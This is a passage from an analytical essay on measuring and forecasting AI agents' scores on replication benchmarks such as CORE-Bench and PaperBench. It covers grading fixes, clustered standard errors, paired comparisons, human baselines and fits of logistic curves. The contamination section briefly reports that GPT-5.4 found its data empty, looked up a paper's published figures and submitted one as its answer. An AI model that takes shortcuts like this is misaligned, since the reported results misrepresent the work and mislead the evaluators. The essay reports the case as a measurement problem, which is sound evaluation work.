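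Of the 45 tasks, 31 needed repair or removal. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, edited 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Shortcuts raise a score and grading errors lower it, so we can't tell from the original score alone whether it was too high or too low. The manual check of December 2025 had dealt mainly with answers wrongly marked as failures.

Accuracy is still saturated on v1.1. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 97.4% in Codex CLI, as did GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues also ran each of three models in three programs.

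| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode (open-source software) | Developer's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium reasoning) | 84.6% (high reasoning) | 94.9% (Codex CLI, medium reasoning) |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points on the original benchmark to 8 here. The tasks and the grading rules had both changed, so it isn't clear why. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, which counts against Kapoor's guess that the agent's instructions generally hold back stronger models, although GPT-5.4 did badly with the same agent.

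The logs show some of the software's effects. GPT-5.4 read a figure with a vision model in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it mostly worked from the code's text output. When the authors' code failed, agents in Codex CLI made a targeted repair 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Agents that made a targeted repair got the right answer about 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the code and wrote their own got it 68% of the time.

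High scores could also come from developers adjusting their software to one benchmark. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues assembled CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), 19 tasks mostly from engineering and physics, which the original did not cover. Twelve Codex CLI agents scored between 84.2% and 100%, with GPT-5 at 89.5%, slightly above its score on v1.1. Skill at rerunning code therefore seems to carry over to other fields. But 19 tasks give only a coarse measurement, and the format is the same as the original's. The original pool of tasks also dates from the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would do on newly published papers.

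Five models were each run five more times to measure reliability. The more accurate models also gave more consistent results. On average, the agents passed 93% of the time but reported only 32% confidence, and no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A laboratory using such agents could not rely on their stated confidence to decide which results to check.

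### Hours, tokens and attempts

Nadgir and colleagues gave agents in CORE-Agent five hours per task and agents in the other programs 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of these Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct answer. Opus 4.6's lower score with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent may therefore reflect the time limit more than the software. Rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer limit would settle this.

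A time limit can also hold scores down as models improve. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped PaperBench agents at one hour because the agents tested at launch had gained little after that. The cap was sensible for those agents, but a newer agent that can work productively for ten hours would lose most of its advantage under it, and the series of scores would level off even though the models were still improving. Grading copies of the submission after, say, one, three, six and twelve hours would show whether the score was still rising when the agent had to stop.

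Token budgets mattered less on v1.1, at least near the top of the score range. GPT-5.4 scored 92.3% in Codex CLI at low reasoning effort and 97.4% at the highest, a difference of two tasks. In the original results, Opus 4.1 did worse with more reasoning. A forecaster should still record the setting, because it could have a larger effect on harder tasks.

Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal. If an agent solves each task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

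$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, a 42% success rate per attempt would give an 80% chance of at least one success in three. The real gain is usually smaller, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks again. Selecting the best result from several runs or agent programs also raises a score, but less visibly. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best of the three programs for each task, after seeing the results, would have given it 100%. Kapoor made a mild selection of this kind in the HAL comparison by taking the better of two CORE-Agent runs. The safest figure for a series is the average over single attempts, with the number of runs stated.

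### Replacing the judge

A forecaster following PaperBench for years will probably have to change LLM judges, since developers retire old models and agents can become more capable than the judge grading them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a new judge can change a score even when the graded answers stay the same. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and the original judge of a mathematics benchmark disagreed substantially, even on problems with exact answers.

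Suppose a judge passes a share $t$ of the items that are truly correct and a share $f$ of those that are wrong. A submission whose true score is $q$ then receives

$$S = f + (t - f)\,q.$$

In an invented example, an old judge has $t = 0.85$ and $f = 0.10$, and a new one has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. A submission with a true score of 40% gets 40% from the old judge and 41% from the new one, so anyone who compared them only on submissions of this quality would think them interchangeable. At a true score of 90%, the old judge gives 77.5% and the new one 86%. If the judge changed just as strong models arrived, the higher scores would look like faster progress.

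A comparison of two judges on the same submissions should include strong submissions, and an expert should settle a sample of the disagreements. In Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, the benchmark of Starace and colleagues first runs the agent and saves its submissions, then grades them in a separate step with whichever judge the user selects. A forecaster can therefore regrade old submissions without rerunning the agents.

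### Contamination as papers age

Contamination becomes more likely as a benchmark's papers age. Agents with web access can also look up results during the test. Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents full web access, and in one run GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty, searched for the paper's published figures, and submitted one from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right figure, a grader that checked only the answer would have passed it. Searching the logs can catch such cases but can't show what a model learned in training.

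One test for training contamination is whether models do better on older items. Liu and colleagues found no detectable relation on SWE-bench Verified between a problem's year and how often the top ten systems solved it (correlation −0.07, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.01). Yet OpenAI cited training on the solutions as one of its two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Both findings can hold, because age makes no difference if models have seen old and recent problems alike. The test would have even less power on PaperBench, because all 20 papers come from the same conference.

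A private test set helps against some forms of contamination. The HAL team had kept one for CORE-Bench and planned to open it once agents passed 80%. It consists of publicly available papers that the team hasn't named, so developers can't tune their software to them, but a model may still have been trained on them.

Fresh papers give a stronger check, provided that an older model attempts them too. Let $O$ be a set of old papers and $F$ a set published after the new model's training data ends, and choose an older model whose training predates both sets. The estimated effect of contamination is

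$$(\text{new}_O - \text{new}_F) - (\text{old}_O - \text{old}_F).$$

If the new model scores 80% on the old papers and 60% on the fresh ones, the fresh papers might just be harder. If the older model drops from 30% to 25%, difficulty accounts for about 5 points of the new model's 20-point drop and contamination for perhaps 15. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are so far apart, so the calculation is worth repeating in logits. The comparison also requires that the older model still be available to run.

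## Working out the error on a score from ten or twenty papers

At PaperBench's launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, with a published standard error of 0.8 points. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. The 0.8 points is about right for how much the score would vary if Claude attempted the same 20 papers again. But a forecaster wants to know how Claude would do on machine learning papers like these in general, and for that the standard error is about 2 points with 20 papers and nearly 3 with ten.

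### Why 8,316 items are not 8,316 observations

The most tempting calculation gives a much smaller error. If all $N$ graded items were independent, a score $p$ would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is 0.45 points for a score of 21% on 8,316 items. A forecaster who believed this would take a gain of a point and a half between two models as real progress.

Items from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. A submission without the script reproduce.sh fails every execution item and every result item in its rubric. In the rubric for a paper on physics-informed neural networks, 1,815 of the 1,963 items check that a particular run took place, so one broken script could make hundreds of them fail.

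Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each paper has $m$ items, and any two items from the same paper have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

PaperBench has about 416 items per paper. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between items from the same paper, the variance grows by a factor of 42.5 and the standard error rises from 0.45 to about 2.9 points. The 8,316 items then carry as much information as 196 independent ones. For simplicity, this calculation gives every item the same weight and every paper the same number of items. The rubrics actually range from 69 to 1,963 items, and because PaperBench averages over papers, the largest rubric supplies 24% of the items but only 5% of the score.

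Dividing each rubric into more items doesn't make the score more precise. In the example above, a million items per rubric would still leave an error of 2.9 points. Starace and colleagues argue that counting papers "can be misleading" because each agent faces thousands of different requirements, which is a fair point about how many skills the benchmark covers.

The correlation has to be estimated from data because it varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified, and 0.74 between variants of the same problem in GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. On GSM-Symbolic, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Other replication benchmarks share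 PaperBench's structure. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, has 3,128 graded checkpoints but only 39 studies.

### Measuring the spread between papers

A simpler method avoids the correlation altogether. The forecaster treats each paper's score as a single observation, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of these scores, and divides by the square root of the number of papers:

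$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the error would be 4.5 points for 20 papers and 6.3 for ten. Starace and colleagues published the launch models' score for each paper in each run, so the standard deviation for those models can be calculated rather than assumed. Averaging the three runs for each paper gives the figures below.

| Model and agent software | Average score | Standard deviation between papers | Error, 20 papers | Error, 10 papers |
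|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, first software | 13.2% | 7.7 points | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first software | 19.8% | 8.9 points | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| o1, second software | 24.4% | 10.9 points | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Assumed value | – | 20 points | 4.5 | 6.3 |

(Claude's per-paper scores average 19.8%, slightly below the headline 21.0%.)

The measured spread is about half the assumed one. It also rises with the score, at least partly because a model that scores near zero on most papers has little room to vary. If the standard deviation stayed proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, it would be about 12 points for a model that averages 50%. So assuming 20 points looks cautious, though a newer agent that replicated most papers well and failed completely on a few could have a larger spread.

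All these standard errors are calculated as if the 20 papers were a random sample of machine learning research. The selection rules make the sample narrower than the field, and no standard error accounts for this difference.

### More runs or more papers

An agent's score on the same paper can change a lot between attempts. Claude's three runs on a paper about selecting training data scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4%. Across all 20 papers, the standard deviation between runs on the same paper was 6.6 points. Removing this variation from the spread in the table leaves differences of about 8.0 points between the papers themselves.

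Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources in the same way. With $n$ papers and $R$ runs of each,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2/R}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between papers and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between runs. More papers reduce both parts of the error, while more runs reduce only the second. For Claude, the formula gives these errors in points:

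| Papers | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

One attempt at each of 40 papers gives a smaller error than any number of attempts at 20. Adding runs is easier than adding papers, though, because writing the rubric for a new paper took several weeks. But a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports a cost of about $832 for a full evaluation under its own grading setup and describes even this as a limit on repeated evaluation.

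Published errors often reflect only the variation between runs. That variation alone gives an error of about 0.9 points for both Claude and o1 with the first software, close to the 0.8 that Starace and colleagues report for Claude. Their figure of 0.3 for o1 looks too small even as a measure of variation between runs, since o1's three runs averaged 15.0%, 11.5% and 13.3%. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test based on astrophysics papers, warns that scores on its small additional set can vary by about 5% between runs.

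The judge is a third source of error. Some of its mistakes are random, so the same judge can mark the same submission differently on a second reading. The 6.6-point variation between runs already includes these random mistakes, which largely average out over hundreds of items. If a judge marked 17% of items wrongly, and each mistake was independent of the others, the error would be about 1.8 points on a paper with 416 items and 0.4 points on an average of 20 such papers.

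A judge's consistent mistakes don't average out. If it regularly accepts code that looks right but wouldn't work, it will inflate the score in every run and on every paper. Human graders can estimate the size of this error, but here too the number of papers matters more than the number of items. Starace and colleagues checked their judge on submissions for just five papers, so its accuracy on other kinds of paper is fairly uncertain.

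### The dispute over intervals

Turning a standard error into a confidence interval requires an assumption about how the average score is distributed. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal, so his 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. When questions come in groups, he uses a clustered standard error, which can be much larger than the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large.

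Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Neither clustered standard errors nor the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, solved the problem. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every test size.

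The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulation drew the true scores from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal distribution. They disagree with Miller mostly about small tests, since his own example calls for about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of three points.

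When papers are the same size and weighted equally, Miller's clustered formula calculates the standard error from the spread between paper averages, but divides by $n$ where the usual sample variance divides by $n-1$. This makes the error 3% too small with 20 papers, 5% too small with ten and 18% too small with three. Using multipliers from the normal distribution makes the confidence interval even more too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that clustered errors need about 50 groups. It also cites a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%, instead of 5%, with 11 to 20 groups.

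For an average over papers, a reasonable fix is to divide by $n-1$ and take the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few observations. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 papers, 2.26 for ten and 4.30 for three. This widens Claude's interval from ±3.9 to ±4.2 points on 20 papers, and from ±5.5 to ±6.4 on ten. At these sizes, which interval is used matters much less than counting papers instead of items.

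The choice of formula matters more when a score is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 38 of the 39 tasks on the corrected CORE-Bench, and the normal formula gives an interval from 92% to 102%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent pass-or-fail questions, runs from 87% to 99.5%. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with one program. For that score, the normal formula gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

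When there are few papers, Qiu also suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results and using it to widen the new interval. With ten templates in GSM-Symbolic, resampling the templates gave 85% coverage, while widening the ordinary interval with an outside estimate of the correlation gave at least 93%. A forecaster can do something similar with the launch scores when a developer publishes only an average. The borrowed estimate will suit a typical model better than any particular one, because the correlation in SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most submissions.

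### Comparing two models on the same papers

Some papers are hard for every model. If two models attempt the same papers, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across papers. With ten papers and the assumed standard deviation of 20 points, each score has an error of 6.3. Without pairing, the difference has an error of 8.9 points, and with a correlation of 0.7 this falls to 4.9. Without pairing, it would take 33 papers to get the same precision.

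In the launch data, the correlation between Claude's and o1's scores with the first software is 0.45, and the correlation between o1's scores with the first and second software is 0.82. A correlation of 0.7 therefore seems plausible for successive models from one developer, but less so for models from different companies. Claude led o1 by an average of 6.6 points, with an error of 2.0 points from the paired calculation and 2.6 from the unpaired one. The paired 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.7 points, so Claude was very probably better on papers of this kind with this software, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

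Miller also shows how to plan a test that will detect a given difference. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ points, the number of papers is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,s_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. It was 8.8 points for Claude and o1. The assumed values, 20 points and a correlation of 0.7, give 15.5.

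| True difference | Papers needed, launch spread | Papers needed, assumed spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 68 | 210 |
| 5 points | 25 | 76 |
| 10 points | 7 | 19 |

The smallest numbers are slightly optimistic because they are calculated from the normal curve. Large gains are clear even on 20 papers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* presents AiScientist, agent software that beat the strongest matched baseline by an average of 9.9 and 11.2 points in two PaperBench comparisons. Even with the assumed spread, the error on such a gain is about 3.5 points.

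On OpenAI's ten-paper subset, one model would have to lead another by about 6 points before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, or by about 11 with the assumed spread. OpenAI's charts show averages but not the scores for each paper, so an outsider can't calculate the correlation between two models' scores and has to use an estimate from elsewhere. A new high by two or three points on this subset is therefore weak evidence of progress.

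### From single scores to a trend

Suppose a developer releases four models at equal intervals over a year, from the first day to the last, and tests each on the same papers. The slope of the best straight line has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{slope}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2(1-r)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the error on a single score and $t_i$ the release date in years. The sum in the denominator is 5/9. The factor $1-r$ appears because a paper that is hard for all four models lowers all the scores alike and leaves the slope unchanged. If each model attempted different papers, $r$ would be zero.

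The next table gives the error for both cases, followed by the smallest annual gain that the series would detect 80% of the time.

| Spread between papers | Papers | Error without pairing | Error with pairing | Detectable gain without pairing | Detectable gain with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 20 points, correlation 0.7 | 10 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 24 | 13 |
| Assumed: 20 points, correlation 0.7 | 20 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 17 | 9 |
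| Launch: 8.9 points, correlation 0.45 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 11 | 8 |
| Launch: 8.9 points, correlation 0.45 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |

The two middle models reduce the error very little. With the assumed spread and ten papers, the paired error is 4.6 points using all four models and 4.9 using only the first and last. The length of time the releases cover matters far more. If the same four releases fell within six weeks, the error on the annual gain would be about 40 points. This is roughly the situation with OpenAI's four ten-paper results.

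The table also assumes that the models' true scores lie exactly on a line. Real releases differ in size, purpose and training, so some will score above the line and some below it. If true scores scatter around the line by 5 points, the paired error for ten papers rises from 4.6 to 8.2, and the detectable gain from 13 to 23. Removing this part of the error would take more models rather than more papers.

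A forecaster who has scores for each paper can fit a single model to all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model in which a score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect for the model, a random effect for the group of questions, and a residual. If the forecaster treats each paper as a group and replaces the separate model effects with a linear trend over time, the fit gives the slope directly. The method assumes that the correlation within each group is the same for all groups, which is doubtful for rubrics as different from one another as PaperBench's.

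A steep rise, such as 30 points a year, would be clear under any of these assumptions about the papers. Acceleration is much harder to detect. With four models, the obvious estimate of it is the annual rate between the last two minus the annual rate between the first two. For ten papers, the paired error on this estimate is about 12 points a year with the launch spread and 21 with the assumed one. The rate would have to change by at least 35 points a year for the change to be reliably detectable.

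### How uncertain the human baseline is

Starace and colleagues report a human score of 41.4% based on three papers, one each on simulation-based inference, reinforcement learning without task-specific training, and a method for steering language models.

These three papers may be harder than the rest. With the second software and the 12-hour limit, o1 averaged 20.0% on them and 24.4% on all 20. With the first software, it averaged 6.9% on the three and 13.2% on all 20. Claude, however, did about equally well on both sets. Because the 41.4% comes from these three papers alone, the right comparison is a new model's score on the same three, not its 20-paper average.

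Even that comparison is very uncertain. If human and model scores differ from paper to paper as much as Claude's and o1's did, the error on a three-paper difference is 5.1 points, and a model would need at least 51% on these papers before a 95% interval excluded a tie. With the assumed spread, it would need about 59%. Both figures treat the spread as known. Estimating it from the three differences would mean using the multiplier of 4.30, which would more than double the required lead. Which papers are hard probably also varies more between people and models than between two models, which would widen the interval further.

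Using only the best of three attempts also raises the human figure. The best of three draws from a normal distribution averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If participants' scores on a paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, the baseline would be about 8.5 points above the average participant. The same selection raises a model's score. o1's best runs on the three papers average 25.6%, compared with 20.0% for all its runs. A fair test would compare either the best scores or the average scores of both humans and models. But nobody knows how the average participant would have scored after 48 hours, because only the leading attempts went on that long.

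The same problems affect claims about code alone. Qwen's 93.0% on Code-Dev is more than 20 points above the 72.4% that the human submissions scored on code items, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. They come from different sets of papers and different judges, and the human participants were also trying to run their experiments and match the results. With the assumed spread, the sampling error on the human figure alone would be 11.5 points.

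A more useful baseline would need many more papers. To estimate the average difference between a person and a model to within 5 points either way, researchers would need at least 12 papers if they use the launch spread, or 37 if they use the assumed spread. At least one person would have to work on each paper for at least 48 hours.

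## Fitting a curve and testing it on the next model

Once the scores are comparable and have error estimates, the forecaster has to choose a curve, decide which models to fit it to, and test whether it predicts anything. With one set of CORE-Bench Hard scores, all from the same agent software under the same grading, the predicted date at which agents reach 90% can range from March 2026 to 2033, depending on which models the forecaster includes.

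### Three candidate curves

The simplest candidate is a straight line,

$$p = a + bt,$$

where $p$ is the score, $t$ the release date in months and $b$ the monthly gain. It needs only two numbers, but a rising line sooner or later passes 100%.

A straight line in logits avoids this:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt.$$

In percentages, this is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. A gain of 0.24 logits takes a model from 50% to 56%, but from 90% only to 92%. The shape makes sense if most tasks are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard, because steadily improving models will solve the medium tasks quickly and the hardest ones slowly. It fits badly if the hard tasks are all hard for the same reason, because scores may then stay flat for a year and jump when a model overcomes that obstacle.

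The logistic curve with a free ceiling adds a third number:

$$p = \frac{L}{1+\exp(-k(t-t_0))}.$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the growth rate, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, the date at which the score is half the ceiling. With $L$ fixed at 100%, the curve is the same as the straight line in logits, where $k = b$ and $t_0 = -a/b$.

Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite logits. A common fix is to add half a task to both the solved and unsolved counts, so the logit for 39 out of 39 becomes ln(39.5/0.5), or about 4.4. Fitting the solved counts directly with logistic regression is usually better. It accepts perfect scores and gives less weight to scores near 0% or 100%, whose logits are less precise.

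### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

Far below the midpoint, the exponential term in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so

$$p \approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}.$$

This is ordinary exponential growth. Doubling $L$ and moving $t_0$ later by $(\ln 2)/k$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so you can't tell from early scores whether the ceiling is low and near or high and further off. The table compares two invented curves with a growth rate of 0.2 a month. One has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at month 18, and the other a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint about three and a half months later.

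| Month | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| 18 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 38.4% | 62.4% |
| 36 | 48.7% | 94.8% |

For the first year, the curves differ by at most 1.5 points, less than the error on a typical PaperBench score. Two years later, one forecast is almost twice the other.

The growth rate also depends only slightly on the ceiling when scores are low. A logistic curve grows at the relative rate $k(1 - p/L)$, where $p$ is the score and $L$ is the ceiling. At a score of 5%, that rate is 0.90$k$ with a ceiling of 50% and 0.95$k$ with a ceiling of 100%. To tell the ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect that small difference in growth.

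Researchers who fit growth models in biology know this problem well. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that early data determine the growth rate but not the maximum. Adding data from the middle of the curve helps somewhat, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) still reports an extremely wide confidence region for the maximum.

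*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) tested how well one can estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from five points leading up to its midpoint. The true ceiling was 1 and each point had a random error of 0.05. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Individual estimates varied a good deal, even though the conditions were favorable because the data really came from a logistic curve.

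Real growth may slow down in some other way. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Below that level, nobody could estimate the ceiling, even from unlimited, error-free data. Similarly, they point out that the first users of a new technology may behave quite differently from the later majority. Replication tasks could also differ in this way. If agents first solve the papers whose code needs only a missing library, their progress on those papers is little help in predicting how they will do on papers whose code needs real repair.

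Free-ceiling fits also tend to put the midpoint close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real midpoint. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level. If the best agent scores 20% on a benchmark, for example, the estimated ceiling may be about 40%. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows very early.

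*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, estimating its ceiling from the data, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had described the same trend as exponential, but the logistic curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is biased towards the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its three parameters to minimise this error, while METR fitted two parameters to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the fit only on the data they had used to make it, and they present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than as a forecast.

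Later models show that the fitted midpoint of June 2025 was much too early. A logistic curve can't double again once it has passed its midpoint. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the fitted midpoint, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but even 8 hours would be more than double GPT-5's time horizon.

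Unlike people who forecast epidemics or sales, benchmark forecasters know that the ceiling $L$ can't exceed 100%, and they can often estimate it by auditing the tasks and the grading. Fixing $L$ at the audited value, and repeating the fit with slightly higher and lower values, is better than estimating it from a handful of early scores.

### Two fits to CORE-Bench Hard

This example uses four Claude models because they have scores in both Claude Code and the benchmark's own CORE-Agent. The Claude Code scores come from the HAL results page *Claude Code*. For CORE-Agent, the table uses the better of each model's two runs on the page *CORE-Agent*. All scores use the original grading, and $t$ is the number of months since the release of Sonnet 4.

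| Model | Release, 2025 | $t$ | Solved with Claude Code | Logit | Solved with CORE-Agent | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 0 | 21 of 45 | −0.134 | 15 of 45 | −0.693 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 2.46 | 19 of 45 | −0.314 | 23 of 45 | 0.044 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 4.27 | 28 of 45 | 0.499 | 20 of 45 | −0.223 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 6.11 | 35 of 45 | 1.253 | 19 of 45 | −0.314 |

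Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With $y$ for the logit, its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

For Claude Code, the average date is 3.21 months and the average logit is 0.326. The slope is 4.824/20.40, or 0.236 logits a month, and the line starts at 0.326 − 0.236 × 3.21, or −0.433. A score of 90% has a logit of 2.197, which the line reaches after (2.197 + 0.433)/0.236 = 11.1 months, in late April 2026.

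For CORE-Agent, the upper sum is only 1.047, so the slope is 0.051 and the line reaches 90% after 51.8 months, in September 2029. With only the standard runs, the slope is 0.070 and the line reaches 90% in October 2028. With only the high-reasoning runs, the slope is 0.064 and the date is the end of 2028.

The two forecasts for the same four models are more than three years apart, and both were out of date before anyone could have made them. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a check that had already put Opus 4.5 at 95% in December 2025. Nobody could have seen this from the curve, because the missing score points came from grading errors.

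The old grading also casts doubt on what the April 2026 date means. If its errors held the ceiling at about 82%, no agent could have reached 90%. Refitting the Claude Code series with $L$ at 82% raises the growth rate from 0.24 to 0.42 a month, and the refitted curve reaches 90% of that ceiling in mid-November 2025, just before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The scores hardly help to choose between the two ceilings, because the curve misses them by about 7 points on average with a ceiling of 100% and by about 9 with a ceiling of 82%, and the sampling error on a single score is about 7 points. An audit of the grading would have been more useful than scores from one or two more models.

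Whether the line is fitted in percentages or in logits matters less here. The percentage line through the Claude Code scores rises by 5.4 points a month and reaches 90% in early March 2026, seven or eight weeks before the logit line. It passes 100% in late April.

With only four points, the slopes are very uncertain too. Their standard errors, estimated from the scatter of the points around each line, are 0.095 for Claude Code and 0.074 for CORE-Agent. Fitting two parameters to four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way. That makes the Claude Code slope 0.24 ± 0.41 and the CORE-Agent slope 0.05 ± 0.32. Both intervals include zero, so neither fit rules out that scores would never reach 90%.

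### Predicting Opus 4.5 from the earlier models

A curve can fit past scores well and still predict new ones poorly. In a hold-out test, the forecaster removes the newest model, fits the curve to the other models' scores and compares its prediction with the newest model's actual score. The test is fair only if the forecaster chooses the curve, the ceiling and the list of models before looking at the held-out score, and if the agent software and the grading stay the same throughout.

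A line fitted to the first three Claude Code points has a slope of 0.135 logits a month. Extending it to 24 November 2025 gives 0.540 logits, or 63.2%. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%, so the prediction was 14.6 points too low, or between six and seven of the 45 tasks. The prediction falls to 60% if the forecaster uses only the months of release instead of the exact release dates.

Two simpler methods did about as well. A straight line in percentages also predicts 63.2%, and assuming that the next model would match Sonnet 4.5 gives 62.2%. The test is therefore no evidence that the logit line predicts better than the straight line, and hardly any evidence that it predicts better than assuming no progress.

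With CORE-Agent, the first three points predict a score of 54.4% for Opus 4.5, but it scored 42.2%. Opus 4.5 was well above the trend with Claude Code and well below it with CORE-Agent, so the Claude Code result alone is weak evidence that models were improving faster than before.

A miss of 15 points also says little unless we know how large a miss to expect. The usual standard error for a new point at date $t$ is

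$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}},$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of the points from the line. With three points there is only one degree of freedom for estimating $s$, and the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way. Here it runs from about 0.01% to 99.99%, so no score that Opus 4.5 was at all likely to get could have contradicted the forecast. A forecaster could instead borrow a value of $s$ from the sampling error of a 45-task test, which is about 0.3 logits for a score near 50%. The interval then runs from 38% to 82% and still includes the observed score.

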